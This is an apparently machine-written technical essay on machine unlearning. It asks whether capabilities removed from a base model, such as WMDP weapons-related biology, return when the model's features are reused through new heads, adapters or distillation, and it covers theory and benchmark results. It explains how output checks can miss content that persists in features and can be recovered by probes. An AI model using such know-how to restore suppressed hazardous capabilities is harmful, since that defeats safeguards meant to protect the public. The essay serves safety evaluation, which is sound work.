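# Does a removed capability return when a model's features are reused downstream?

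## What removal, reuse and return mean

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or behaviour. Developers use it to remove private records, copyrighted text, biases, planted behaviours and information that could help someone build a weapon, mostly because retraining a large model from scratch costs too much. The model they change is often a base model, a pretrained model that other people use to build their own systems. Those people usually replace its last layer, train it further, train a smaller model on its answers, or use only the intermediate values it computes. A removal that holds in the base model may not hold in the systems they build.

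*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote to stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Zephyr-7B, an open language model, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly. After the researchers applied a removal method called RMU, it answered 31.2% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Judged by its answers, the model had lost most of its hazardous biology knowledge but little of its general knowledge.

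Suppose three teams each take something different from the unlearned Zephyr. To sort research abstracts by topic, the first removes the part that writes text and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations. The second trains an add-on for answering veterinary questions. The third has the model write a million answers and trains a much smaller model on them. None of the teams wants weapons knowledge or tests for it.

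A neural network turns an input into a series of internal vectors, layer by layer, and these vectors are its features. The head is the last part of the network, which turns features into predictions. In a language model, the head is the layer that scores how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary is to come next. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, write the whole model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h produces the features and g is the head. An embedding is a feature vector used on its own, for instance to find similar documents.

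A developer can make content disappear from f by changing g alone. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) did this deliberately in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*. They froze all of an image classifier except its head, then trained the head for 6.2 seconds to copy the original outputs with one class masked out. The result beat five published unlearning methods on one standard output test and came second on another, even though the features were unchanged. This is suppression, which hides a capability from the outputs, whereas erasure also removes it from the features and weights. Anyone who replaces the head of a model that was only suppressed gets the original features intact.

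### How developers remove things

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses three common unlearning methods, each representing a family of methods. All three need a forget set of examples whose content should be removed and a retain set of examples whose content should be kept.

Gradient difference trains a model to minimise −L_forget + L_retain, which raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. The loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct text, so the forget-set text becomes less probable while the retain-set text stays probable. The objective does not specify which tokens gain the lost probability. As *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out, making the correct token less probable does not guarantee a more uncertain prediction, since the model can become confident in another token.

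Entropy maximisation trains the model towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability on forget-set inputs, while ordinary training continues on the retain set. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prefer this target because it is well defined, whereas nobody can predict how a language model that had never seen the forget set would answer questions about it.

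RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's features. On forget-set text it pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction, and on retain-set text it keeps them close to the original model's activations. An early version in *The WMDP Benchmark* instead computed the direction by subtracting the model's activations for a prompt about being an expert from those for a prompt about being a novice. That version updated only three layers and left the rest of the network unchanged, which is relevant if someone later trains the whole network.

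Finally, a developer can retrain the model from scratch without the data, which produces the retrained reference, or "oracle". *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) treats the oracle as the gold standard, because a model cannot retain the influence of data it was never trained on. But retraining is slow. For an image classifier trained on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet-1K, Jeon and colleagues needed about 44 hours to retrain, compared with 82 minutes for the quickest shortcut they tested. For a language model, according to Yuan and colleagues, someone would also have to find every relevant passage in an enormous corpus.

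### What each kind of reuse passes on

| Route of reuse | What the downstream team does | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| New head | Trains a fresh classifier on frozen features | Features only |
| Embedding search and retrieval | Stores documents as embeddings and fetches those nearest to a query, often as reading matter for a language model | Features only |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the model's weights on its own data | Weights |
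| Adapter | Trains a small set of added weights, often low-rank (LoRA), on top of frozen base weights | Weights |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models into one | Weights |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision | Weights |
| Hard-label distillation | Trains a student on text that the teacher model wrote | Outputs only |
| Logit distillation | Trains a student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token | Outputs only |

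Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of models, lists four relations between a derived model and its base in its *Model Cards* documentation: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. In all four, the derived model uses the base model's weights. The scheme has no separate label for a distilled student or a search index.

According to *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page on releasing models, an adapter release usually contains the added weights and a configuration file, while a merged release folds the adapter into a full copy of the base model. So the veterinary team may publish a small file that contains none of Zephyr's own weights. What the finished system can do then depends on which version of Zephyr the user loads with it. If the user loads the original by mistake, the system will have the hazardous biology capability, but only because it was never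 removed from that version. An experiment that mixed up the two versions couldn't show whether a removed capability had returned.

Calling distillation "outputs only" is likewise accurate only if the student starts from random weights, or at least from weights that never held the removed content. Lee and colleagues also trained students that started from the original model's weights. Such a student inherits through both its starting weights and the outputs it is trained on. The two kinds of student behaved very differently under later training.

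### Three meanings of "return"

People who say removed knowledge "comes back" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Saying that a capability returns may mean that a new head can read the content from the features. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, test this by freezing an unlearned language model and training a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer. They train on part of the forget set and test on the rest. One question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO, a variant of running training backwards, answered 2004, while the decoder reading one of its late layers answered 2005. One correct year could be a lucky guess, so they score many held-out answers. Because the decoder is trained on forget-set answers, a positive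 result shows that the features hold the content, not that an ordinary user would encounter it. The result also depends on the decoder, since a simple linear probe can fail where a text-generating decoder succeeds.

Return can also mean that the content reappears after training on harmless data. For example, the system might answer WMDP questions better than before after the veterinary adapter was trained only on material about cats and cattle. Since the new data contained none of the removed material, the improvement would have to come from something left in the weights or from general biology that the training sharpened. Telling those two apart takes a comparison model. This is probably the most worrying kind of return for developers who build in good faith, because it can happen without anyone trying to recover the content.

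The last possibility is that the system relearns the content from fewer examples, or in fewer steps, than a never-exposed model would need. The definition includes this comparison because any capable model will learn some Korean if it trains on enough Korean. Yong and colleagues gave image classifiers five samples from a forgotten class and counted passes over the data until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Reference models retrained without the class took 44 to 48 passes, and some never reached 90%. Classifiers unlearned with a method named SCRUB took only 4 or 5, but by then their accuracy on all the other classes was zero. They were probably giving the same answer to every image, so fast relearning is weak evidence that a capability has returned unless the rest of the model still works.

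The route of reuse limits which kinds of return can happen. If a team uses only frozen features, the base model's weights never change, so the question is what a new head can extract from those features. Systems that inherit weights can show all three kinds of return. A student with fresh weights can be tested for the same three kinds, but anything it got from the teacher must have come through the teacher's outputs.

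### Excess recovery

Suppose the abstract-sorting team's classifier turns out to be good at recognising papers on dangerous viruses. Did the removed knowledge return? There is no telling from that one number. The clean experiment builds the same downstream system three times, with the same data, the same design and the same amount of training, on three different bases. Let O be the score on the removed content of the system built on the original model, U the score of the one built on the unlearned model, and R the score of the one built on the retrained reference. Then

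excess recovery = (U − R) / (O − R)

This assumes that a higher score means more of the removed content. A value of 0 means the unlearned base gave the downstream system no more of that content than a base that never learned it. A value of 1 means the removal made no difference downstream.

The Information Difference Index of Jeon and colleagues has the same form, but it replaces the downstream score with mutual information, summed over the layers. Mutual information here measures how much a layer's features reveal about whether an input belongs to the forget set. The index falls below 0 when the method removes more than retraining would have, which they call over-unlearning. It can also exceed 1, and *Erase at the Core* (2026) interprets such values as a sign that the model holds more forget-set information than the original did. Lee and colleagues plot a similar ratio, but in theirs higher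 values are better, and 1 means the model is as robust as one trained on filtered data.

Some invented numbers show how R affects the result. If O is 90, U is 80 and R is 40, excess recovery is 40/50, or 0.8, and the removal has mostly failed downstream. If R is 78, with O and U unchanged, excess recovery is 2/12, or about 0.17, and any decent base model would have scored nearly as high as U.

In practice, R can be far from zero. When Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on frozen features, even the retrained reference reached up to 41% on a class excluded from its original training (some unlearned models passed 82%), because features learned from nine classes of image are of some use for a tenth. Text scores have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on biographies of invented authors, with the forget-set authors left out. Its answers about the missing authors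 still scored 0.41 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, because it had learned the usual wording of such answers. It had no access to the facts, and a GPT-4o judge classed its answers to 74% of the questions as hallucinations.

Evaluators must also choose which retrained model to use. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate removing the influence of particular examples ("untraining") from removing the whole concept those examples represent ("unlearning"). If the forget set is 1,000 virology papers and the training corpus contains 50,000 more, a model retrained without the 1,000 will still be good at virology, and R will be close to O. The proper reference for removing a capability is a model retrained without all 51,000.

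When R is close to O, the ratio becomes useless. If they are equal, it is undefined. If O is 62 and R is 60, one point of noise in U moves excess recovery by 0.5. R is also noisy, because retraining with a different random seed produces a different model. Yong and colleagues retrained ten reference models for this reason. Three of the ten never reached the 90% mark in the relearning test. On one measure of how features shift under retraining, the interval for agreement among the ten ran from 0.44 to 0.65. Yong and colleagues therefore count an unlearned model as different from the retrained ones only if at least 95% of resampled comparisons put it outside the retrained models' interval. A study with only one retrained model cannot account for this variation between seeds.

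Often there is no R. *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, does not include a version of Zephyr retrained without hazardous biology. Replacing R with the 25% guessing rate and applying the formula to the model's own answers gives (31.2 − 25) / (63.7 − 25), or 0.16. But a model trained on ordinary biology and no weapons material would probably beat guessing on these questions, and if it scored 31.2%, the excess would be zero. For some capabilities, nobody could even specify the reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model may learn from many different training examples, so no natural subset could be left out. Researchers get around the problem by using invented facts, as in the biographies, or by training small models twice, once with the unwanted data and once without. Jeon and colleagues also allow another unlearned model to serve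 as the reference, but then zero only means that the model retains no more than that reference does.

A low U can also mislead. In tests by Yong and colleagues, the UNSIR method cut accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but it also cut accuracy on the remaining classes from 98% to 28%. A new head trained on features like those will recover little about any class, including the forgotten one. Excess recovery therefore needs to be reported with a second score for the abilities that were supposed to survive.

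## Theory: features can keep what outputs hide

Jeon and colleagues hid a class of images by retraining only a classifier's head, which left the features unchanged. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a language model. Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much the output reveals about a piece of content and a lower limit on how much the features reveal. The two limits depend on different parts of the model, so the output can reveal almost nothing while the features reveal a lot.

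### The output-insensitivity theorem

A language model produces each token from a context C, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The network below the output layer turns C into a feature vector R. (In the formula for excess recovery, R meant the score of the retrained reference, but from here on it means features.) The output layer has a matrix W, with one row per token in the vocabulary, and a constant vector b. It computes V = WR + b, which gives every token a score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities, from which the model draws its next token, Z. S is the content that should be gone, such as the correct answer to a question about an author the model was meant to forget.

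Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so shifting the features along a direction v that has this effect doesn't change the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues call a unit vector v ε-insensitive if subtracting some constant from every entry of Wv leaves no entry larger than ε in absolute value. When ε is small, a shift along v barely changes the output.

They then split the features into parts:

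R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average feature vector, and μ_S is the average position along v, relative to r₀, of examples with content S. The remaining scatter along v is ζ, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. Any feature vector splits this way, so the equation assumes nothing. The theorem does make two assumptions: ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S, and ζ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Under them,

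I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I is again mutual information, here the amount by which Z or R reduces uncertainty about S, and "|C" means that the observer already knows the context. Var is the variance. N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution and is less than the variance for any other.

The output bound comes from comparing two possible contents, s and s′, with the same noise. Switching between them changes the logits by (μ_s − μ_s′)Wv. The softmax cancels the constant part of Wv, so no logit effectively moves by more than ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions (a standard measure of how much they differ) is at most half the square of the largest logit change. The average squared difference between two independent draws of μ_S is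 twice its variance, so averaging over s and s′ gives a bound of ε² Var(μ_S).

To prove the feature bound, we keep only the position of R along v, measured from the average, which is μ_S + ζ. Discarding the rest of R can only lose information. The remaining information equals the entropy of μ_S + ζ minus the entropy of ζ. The bound follows because N(μ_S + ζ) is at least N(μ_S) + τ² by the entropy power inequality.

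The output layer determines ε, while the network below it determines N(μ_S) and τ². Training could therefore reduce ε to zero without making the features less informative.

### An example with two features and two tokens

Suppose a model sorts research abstracts using two features and a vocabulary of two tokens, "animal" and "plant". R₁ tracks the subject of the abstract. R₂ tracks S, a score for how easily the virus in the abstract spreads, plus some noise ζ. Let S be normal with variance 15 and ζ normal with variance 1, both with mean zero, and let R₁ vary independently of both. The output layer computes

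animal logit = 2R₁ + 5.01R₂

plant logit = −2R₁ + 4.99R₂

The weights on R₂ are large but nearly equal. Subtracting 5 from both leaves 0.01 and −0.01, so ε is 0.01. The output then carries at most 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015 nats of information about S, or about 0.002 bits. Moving R₂ from −4 to 4, which covers about two-thirds of the abstracts, changes the probability of "animal" by at most four percentage points.

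The features, by contrast, hold ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits of information about S. A team that replaces the output layer and trains a new linear head on abstracts with known values of S will get weights near zero on R₁ and near 15/16 on R₂. That head explains 94% of the variation in S.

A threshold can hide a feature, as equal weights can. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies small networks in which an output unit stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Such a unit can keep a useful signal below the threshold, and restoring one number, the unit's old bias, partly exposes the signal again. This requires a saved copy of the bias, and the paper does not claim that unlearning in large language models works the same way.

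### How far the theorem reaches

Taken literally, the theorem's assumptions don't fit an ordinary language model. Such a model computes R from C deterministically, so ζ is a function of C and S and can be independent of them only if it is constant. The output bound has a related problem. The model samples Z using only C, so Z gives no further information about S once C is known. I(S;Z|C) is therefore zero for every output layer, including that of a model that recites the forbidden answer.

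A fairly simple repair is to treat ζ and ξ as variation in how people word their prompts and to drop C from the output bound. The same proof then limits I(S;Z), which is the reading the abstract-sorting example uses. The content must still lie along a single direction, because if ξ also depended on S, the output could reveal the content through ξ.

The feature bound is also uninformative for content with a fixed list of possible values, such as a year. Such a quantity has zero entropy power, so the bound only guarantees that the information is at least zero. The features can still hold the answer. For example, if two candidate years sit at −4 and 4 along v with noise of variance 1, a head that checks the sign picks the wrong year about three times in 100,000.

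For the question of return, I think the more serious difficulty is that mutual information doesn't measure knowledge.

If every question has exactly one correct answer, then any features that distinguish the questions have full mutual information with the answers, even in a model that never learned any of the answers. A retrained reference would therefore score just as high on I(S;R), but the theorem does not include one. Distinguishing knowledge of the answers from mere recognition of the questions requires a limited-capacity head tested on questions it was not trained on, as in the probe experiments that accompany the theorem.

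Nobody has measured ε in a real unlearned model either. The early version of RMU did not change the output layer, so W was just as sensitive after unlearning as before. That method could satisfy the theorem's conditions only by moving content into directions that already had little effect on the output. So the theorem shows that features can keep content that doesn't show in the outputs, but not that the unlearned Zephyr, or any other particular model, will regain a capability.

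### Matching outputs without matching features

The missing comparison with a retrained reference appears in a result that Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich prove in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026). Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one give identical outputs on N inputs. Someone freezes the features of both and takes one gradient step on each head, using a single labelled example xᵢ. The prediction for another input xⱼ then changes by

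−η (φ(xⱼ)·φ(xᵢ)) gᵢ

where η is the step size, φ(x) is the feature vector for x, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. Because the two models made the same prediction for xᵢ, gᵢ is the same for both. They still agree after the step only if the inner product φ(xⱼ)·φ(xᵢ) is the same in both models. Summed over all the examples and scaled for η and gᵢ, the squared disagreement equals ‖ΦΦᵀ − Φ′Φ′ᵀ‖², where the rows of Φ and Φ′ are the two models' feature vectors.

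Suppose the unlearned model has features (R₁, R₂), the retrained model has (R₁, 0), and both heads use only R₁, so their outputs match on every input. Each head then takes one gradient step with η = 0.1 on an input whose features are (0, 4) in the unlearned model and (0, 0) in the retrained one. If the loss gradient with respect to the output is −1, the unlearned model's prediction for another input with the same features rises by 0.1 × 4 × 4 = 1.6, while the retrained model's prediction doesn't change.

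An unlearned model can also end up with less than the reference, so a disagreement between them does not always mean that a removed capability has returned. Dolgova and colleagues construct a small example in which a simple shortcut predicts the label throughout the data. A second pattern also predicts the label, but in opposite directions in the forget set and the rest of the data, and the two effects cancel exactly. The full model therefore learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, however small a fraction of the data that set is, learns the second pattern until it outweighs the shortcut. Unlearning by training on random labels never reaches that balance between the two. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, reaches it but can take almost as long as retraining. An unlearned model may thus be a worse base than the reference for tasks that nobody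 meant to affect.

### Linear erasure

A developer who wants to remove content from the features needs a guarantee that covers heads nobody has trained yet. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) provides one for linear heads when the content is a labelled attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person in a biography. Embeddings "linearly guard" the attribute if no linear predictor can use them to predict it better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss.

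They prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, replacing each embedding with its group's average never raises a linear head's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, the head then receives the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance:

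LEACE(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average embedding. M rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the attribute, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the part that covaries with the attribute. In the abstract-sorting example, LEACE would replace R₂ with its average, and no new head could recover S from what was left.

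LEACE's edits can be small. It removed 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an older language model, by eliminating 17 dimensions, while an earlier method, INLP, eliminated 360 and still left some of the information readable. But LEACE needs a label for each example, and gender or parts of speech are easier to label than the contents of a virology textbook. Its target is also stricter than matching a retrained model, since a reference model trained without the forget set may well beat a constant guess.

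The guarantee covers linear prediction of the attribute across the whole dataset, so a downstream bias can survive erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the theorem because LEACE equalises the average embeddings of men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within the same profession.

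He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the two aims can conflict. In one of their datasets, of chest X-rays, the permitted task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, images with and without tubes have the same average embedding. If the two diagnoses have different averages, the tube and no-tube groups must have different overall averages, because they contain different proportions of each diagnosis. The groups' averages can therefore match both overall and within each diagnosis only if the linear signal for the diagnosis disappears too.

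After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A linear head's AUROC for the permitted diagnosis also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731.

A nonlinear head can also recover group membership when the linear guarantee holds. Suppose one group's embeddings are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the embeddings already satisfy the guarantee and LEACE changes nothing. A head that multiplies the two coordinates still classifies every example correctly.

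He and colleagues found a large difference of this kind on photographs of faces, across 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. A linear head scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear heads averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear heads scored slightly above 0.5 because averages that match in one sample needn't match exactly in another. The guarantee doesn't cover a downstream team that uses its own data or goes on to train the base model's weights.

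Even a head that looks linear can get around the protection. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider four clusters arranged like those four points. A four-class softmax head can identify the cluster, and a second classifier can then recover the group from the predicted class alone. They also erased gender from BERT embeddings with a related method and searched for heads that would leak it. Heads with four to eight classes recovered it almost perfectly. For two-class heads, they prove that the predictions cannot leak an attribute that the embeddings guard, under a simplifying assumption about the heads' probabilities. The leaky heads came from a deliberate search, so an ordinary profession classifier need not behave like them.

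Belrose and colleagues conjecture that to guarantee that no nonlinear head can recover the attribute, one must either destroy other information or know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embeddings could hold the attribute in encrypted form.

### Provable unlearning in topic models

In *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove unlearning guarantees for a base model together with the head built on it. Their base is a topic model, which ignores word order and treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. With n words and r topics, the features form an n × r matrix A. A downstream team trains a head w, a list of r weights, for a task such as telling sports articles from politics articles. The finished classifier needs only the product Aw, which gives one weight per word.

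The unlearned model must be statistically almost indistinguishable from a retrained model with the same kind of noise added. For any set of possible models, the probability of producing a model in that set may differ between the two procedures by at most a factor of e^κ plus a small allowance δ. The unlearned model must also stay accurate. The deletion capacity is the number of documents a method can remove while meeting both conditions, even if an adversary chooses the documents.

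To unlearn from A, Wei and colleagues subtract the deleted documents from the word co-occurrence counts, correct the topics with a single optimisation step, and add random noise to mask the remaining difference from retraining. If the developer releases A and w separately, A itself must go through this procedure, so unlearning is as hard as in the base model. Wei and colleagues then fit a new head to the cleaned A.

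In return, the guarantee covers anything anyone later builds on A, because further processing cannot make two indistinguishable models easier to tell apart. If κ is 0.1 and a test for removed content succeeds on 5% of systems built on retrained models, it succeeds on at most about 5.5% of those built on unlearned ones, plus δ. This condition is much stronger than matching outputs, which a single step on the head can undo.

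If users can reach only the product Aw, the developer can leave A unchanged. Let A′ and w′ be the features and head that retraining would produce. The method looks for a new head v that brings Av as close as possible to A′w′, and adds noise. For a base model trained on m documents, the guaranteed deletion capacities are

releasing A and w: at least c · m / (r²√(nr))

exposing only Aw: at least c′ · mq / (r√(nr))

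where q is the frequency of the rarest topic that the task uses, and c and c′ are constants that don't depend on m. The ratio is qr, ignoring the constants. With r = 100 and q = 0.1, exposing only the product allows ten times as many deletions.

That advantage depends on the task using common topics. With 100 topics, the average topic makes up 1% of the corpus, but q = 0.1 requires every topic in the task to make up at least 10%. If all topics were equally common, q would be 1/r for every task and the factor would be 1. The guaranteed numbers of deletions are also small. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a billion documents and both constants set to 1, the formulas guarantee 100 deletions for the base model and 1,000 for the product. Both figures are minimums from formulas with different constants, so their ratio needn't match the ratio of what the methods can achieve.

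The proofs also require each topic to have at least one word that appears in no other topic. They cover new heads but not further training of A. There is no comparable proof here for a transformer such as Zephyr.

Wei and colleagues call releasing A and w separately "rather unrealistic", because users of a finished classifier don't need either part alone. But publishing an adapter for a public base model is closer to releasing both parts than to releasing only their product, Aw. Anyone who can download the unchanged A can train a new head on it, and the guarantee for Aw doesn't cover that head.

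## Measurements on frozen features

A downstream team might train a new head on frozen features anyway, and the experiment is easy to run. Any capability the new head shows was either already in the features or came from the head's own training data, and most of the difficulty is in telling which.

### ImageNet classes that resemble the new task

Most studies of image unlearning remove one or a few classes from a small dataset. Kim and colleagues instead trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then used nine methods to unlearn 100, 200 or 300 of them. For each set of removed classes, they also retrained a reference model without those classes. They then took the features just below the head for three other image datasets: Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object, photographed and drawn), CUB (200 species of bird) and DomainNet (126 kinds of object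 in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art).

A nearest-neighbour classifier measured how useful the features were. It stores the features and labels of 80% of the images in a collection, and gives each remaining image the most common label among the five stored images whose features are closest in direction to its own. The classifier has no weights to train, so it can use only the similarities that the base model already provides.

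They also compared whole sets of features with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Take n images, subtract the average feature vector, and let the rows of X and Y be the resulting vectors from two models. XXᵀ is then an n × n table of inner products, which records how similar the first model makes each pair of images, and

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of centred features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. Dolgova and colleagues showed that the inner products in these tables determine how a new head learns. When both tables are scaled to norm 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − CKA).

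CKA can miss information that accounts for little of the variation in the features. Suppose model A gives four bird photographs the features (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), where the first number tracks colour and the second tracks species. Model B gives each photograph the same first number, but its second number is always 0. The CKA between the two models is above 0.9999, yet a new head can predict the species from A's features and not from B's.

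Kim and colleagues first removed 100 classes at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The first two columns of figures come from the models' own outputs, and the last three from the nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Model | Forgotten classes | Other classes | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
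| Retrained | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.5 | 79.8 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.3 | 29.7 | 10.4 | 42.2 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the remaining label that the original model ranked highest. DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Both methods appear successful when judged by the model's outputs, but after pseudo-labelling the features still performed within 0.1 points of the original's on downstream tasks. Gradient ascent severely damaged the model.

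But the retrained reference was only 2 to 6.5 points behind the original, so an unlearned model had little advantage to keep. A network that never saw one breed of terrier still has good terrier features if it trained on other breeds. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed classes that resemble the downstream task. They averaged the features of each ImageNet class and each downstream class, ranked the ImageNet classes by the cosine similarity of those averages, and removed the closest 100, 200 or 300. The forget set, and with it the reference, differs for each of the three tasks. These are the nearest-neighbour scores with 100 and 300 classes removed:

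| Model | Office-Home, 100 | Office-Home, 300 | CUB, 100 | CUB, 300 | DomainNet, 100 | DomainNet, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 80.3 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Retrained | 66.1 | 55.1 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 80.6 | 77.1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.2 | 75.6 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| DUCK | 73.6 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 53.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 | 29.9 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

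The reference now scores well below the original on Office-Home and CUB, which makes excess recovery informative. With 300 classes removed, excess recovery for pseudo-labelling is 0.81 on Office-Home, 0.74 on CUB and 0.88 on DomainNet, compared with 0.64, 0.64 and 0.74 for DUCK. The pseudo-labelled models themselves correctly classified at most 1% of test images from the forgotten classes. Even so, a bird identifier built on the unlearned base would reach 35.8% accuracy, compared with 14.0% for one built on a base that never saw those classes.

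Contrastive unlearning separates the features of forgotten images from those of retained ones. When it removed 100 classes, its apparent advantage over the reference came from damage to the model. Accuracy on the retained classes was 61.1% in the Office-Home run, against 76.1% for the reference, and 46.2% against 74.3% in the CUB run. When it removed 300 classes, its accuracy on the retained classes was close to the reference's, and excess recovery rose to 0.62 on Office-Home and 0.54 on CUB.

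The CKA results support the same conclusion, but less firmly. With 100 random classes removed, all nine methods left features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. But an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, and two networks trained separately never match exactly. Kim and colleagues score the retrained model at 100% because they compare it with itself. Yong and colleagues compared separately retrained models on a smaller dataset and found an average CKA of only 0.80 on forgotten images and 0.93 on the rest. Some of the unlearned models' shortfall from 100% would therefore remain even after perfect erasure.

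Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin. However, they started those models, including the retrained reference models, from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that contains nearly all the same classes. The reference models had probably been trained on the forgotten content, so the ResNet-50 results are more reliable.

### Excess recovery for one forgotten class

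Yong and colleagues provide a case small enough to work through by hand. They removed the airplane class from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then froze each model and trained one new linear layer on all ten classes with the correct labels. For POUR-P, a method that projects the final features and leaves the earlier layers alone, the calculation is

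(83.38 − 45.14) / (98.20 − 45.14) = 38.24 / 53.06 = 0.72

About 72% of the gap between the original and the retrained model remained, although POUR-P itself never classified an airplane correctly. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods and each model's CKA with retrained models on the airplane images.

| Model | Output accuracy, airplanes | Probe accuracy, airplanes | Probe accuracy, other classes | Excess recovery | CKA, airplanes |
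|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 45.1 | 98.3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 83.4 | 98.1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 70.2 | 97.4 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 70.2 | 96.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 49.4 | 85.2 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 46.0 | 98.1 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

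UNSIR and Boundary Shrink have low excess recovery partly because they damaged the other classes too. SCRUB is the only method here that comes close to the reference without such damage.

CKA ranks the methods differently from the linear probe. SCRUB's features are less similar to a retrained model's than the original model's are, while POUR-P's are among the most similar. Amnesiac, which trains on wrong labels, has features with almost no similarity to the retrained model's, yet a linear probe on them still recognises three-quarters of airplanes. The two measures can disagree because this CKA uses only airplane images. It compares how two models arrange those images relative to each other, whereas the probe depends on where they lie relative to the other nine classes. The probe is more relevant to a team about to train a classifier.

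### How outputs reach zero while features stay put

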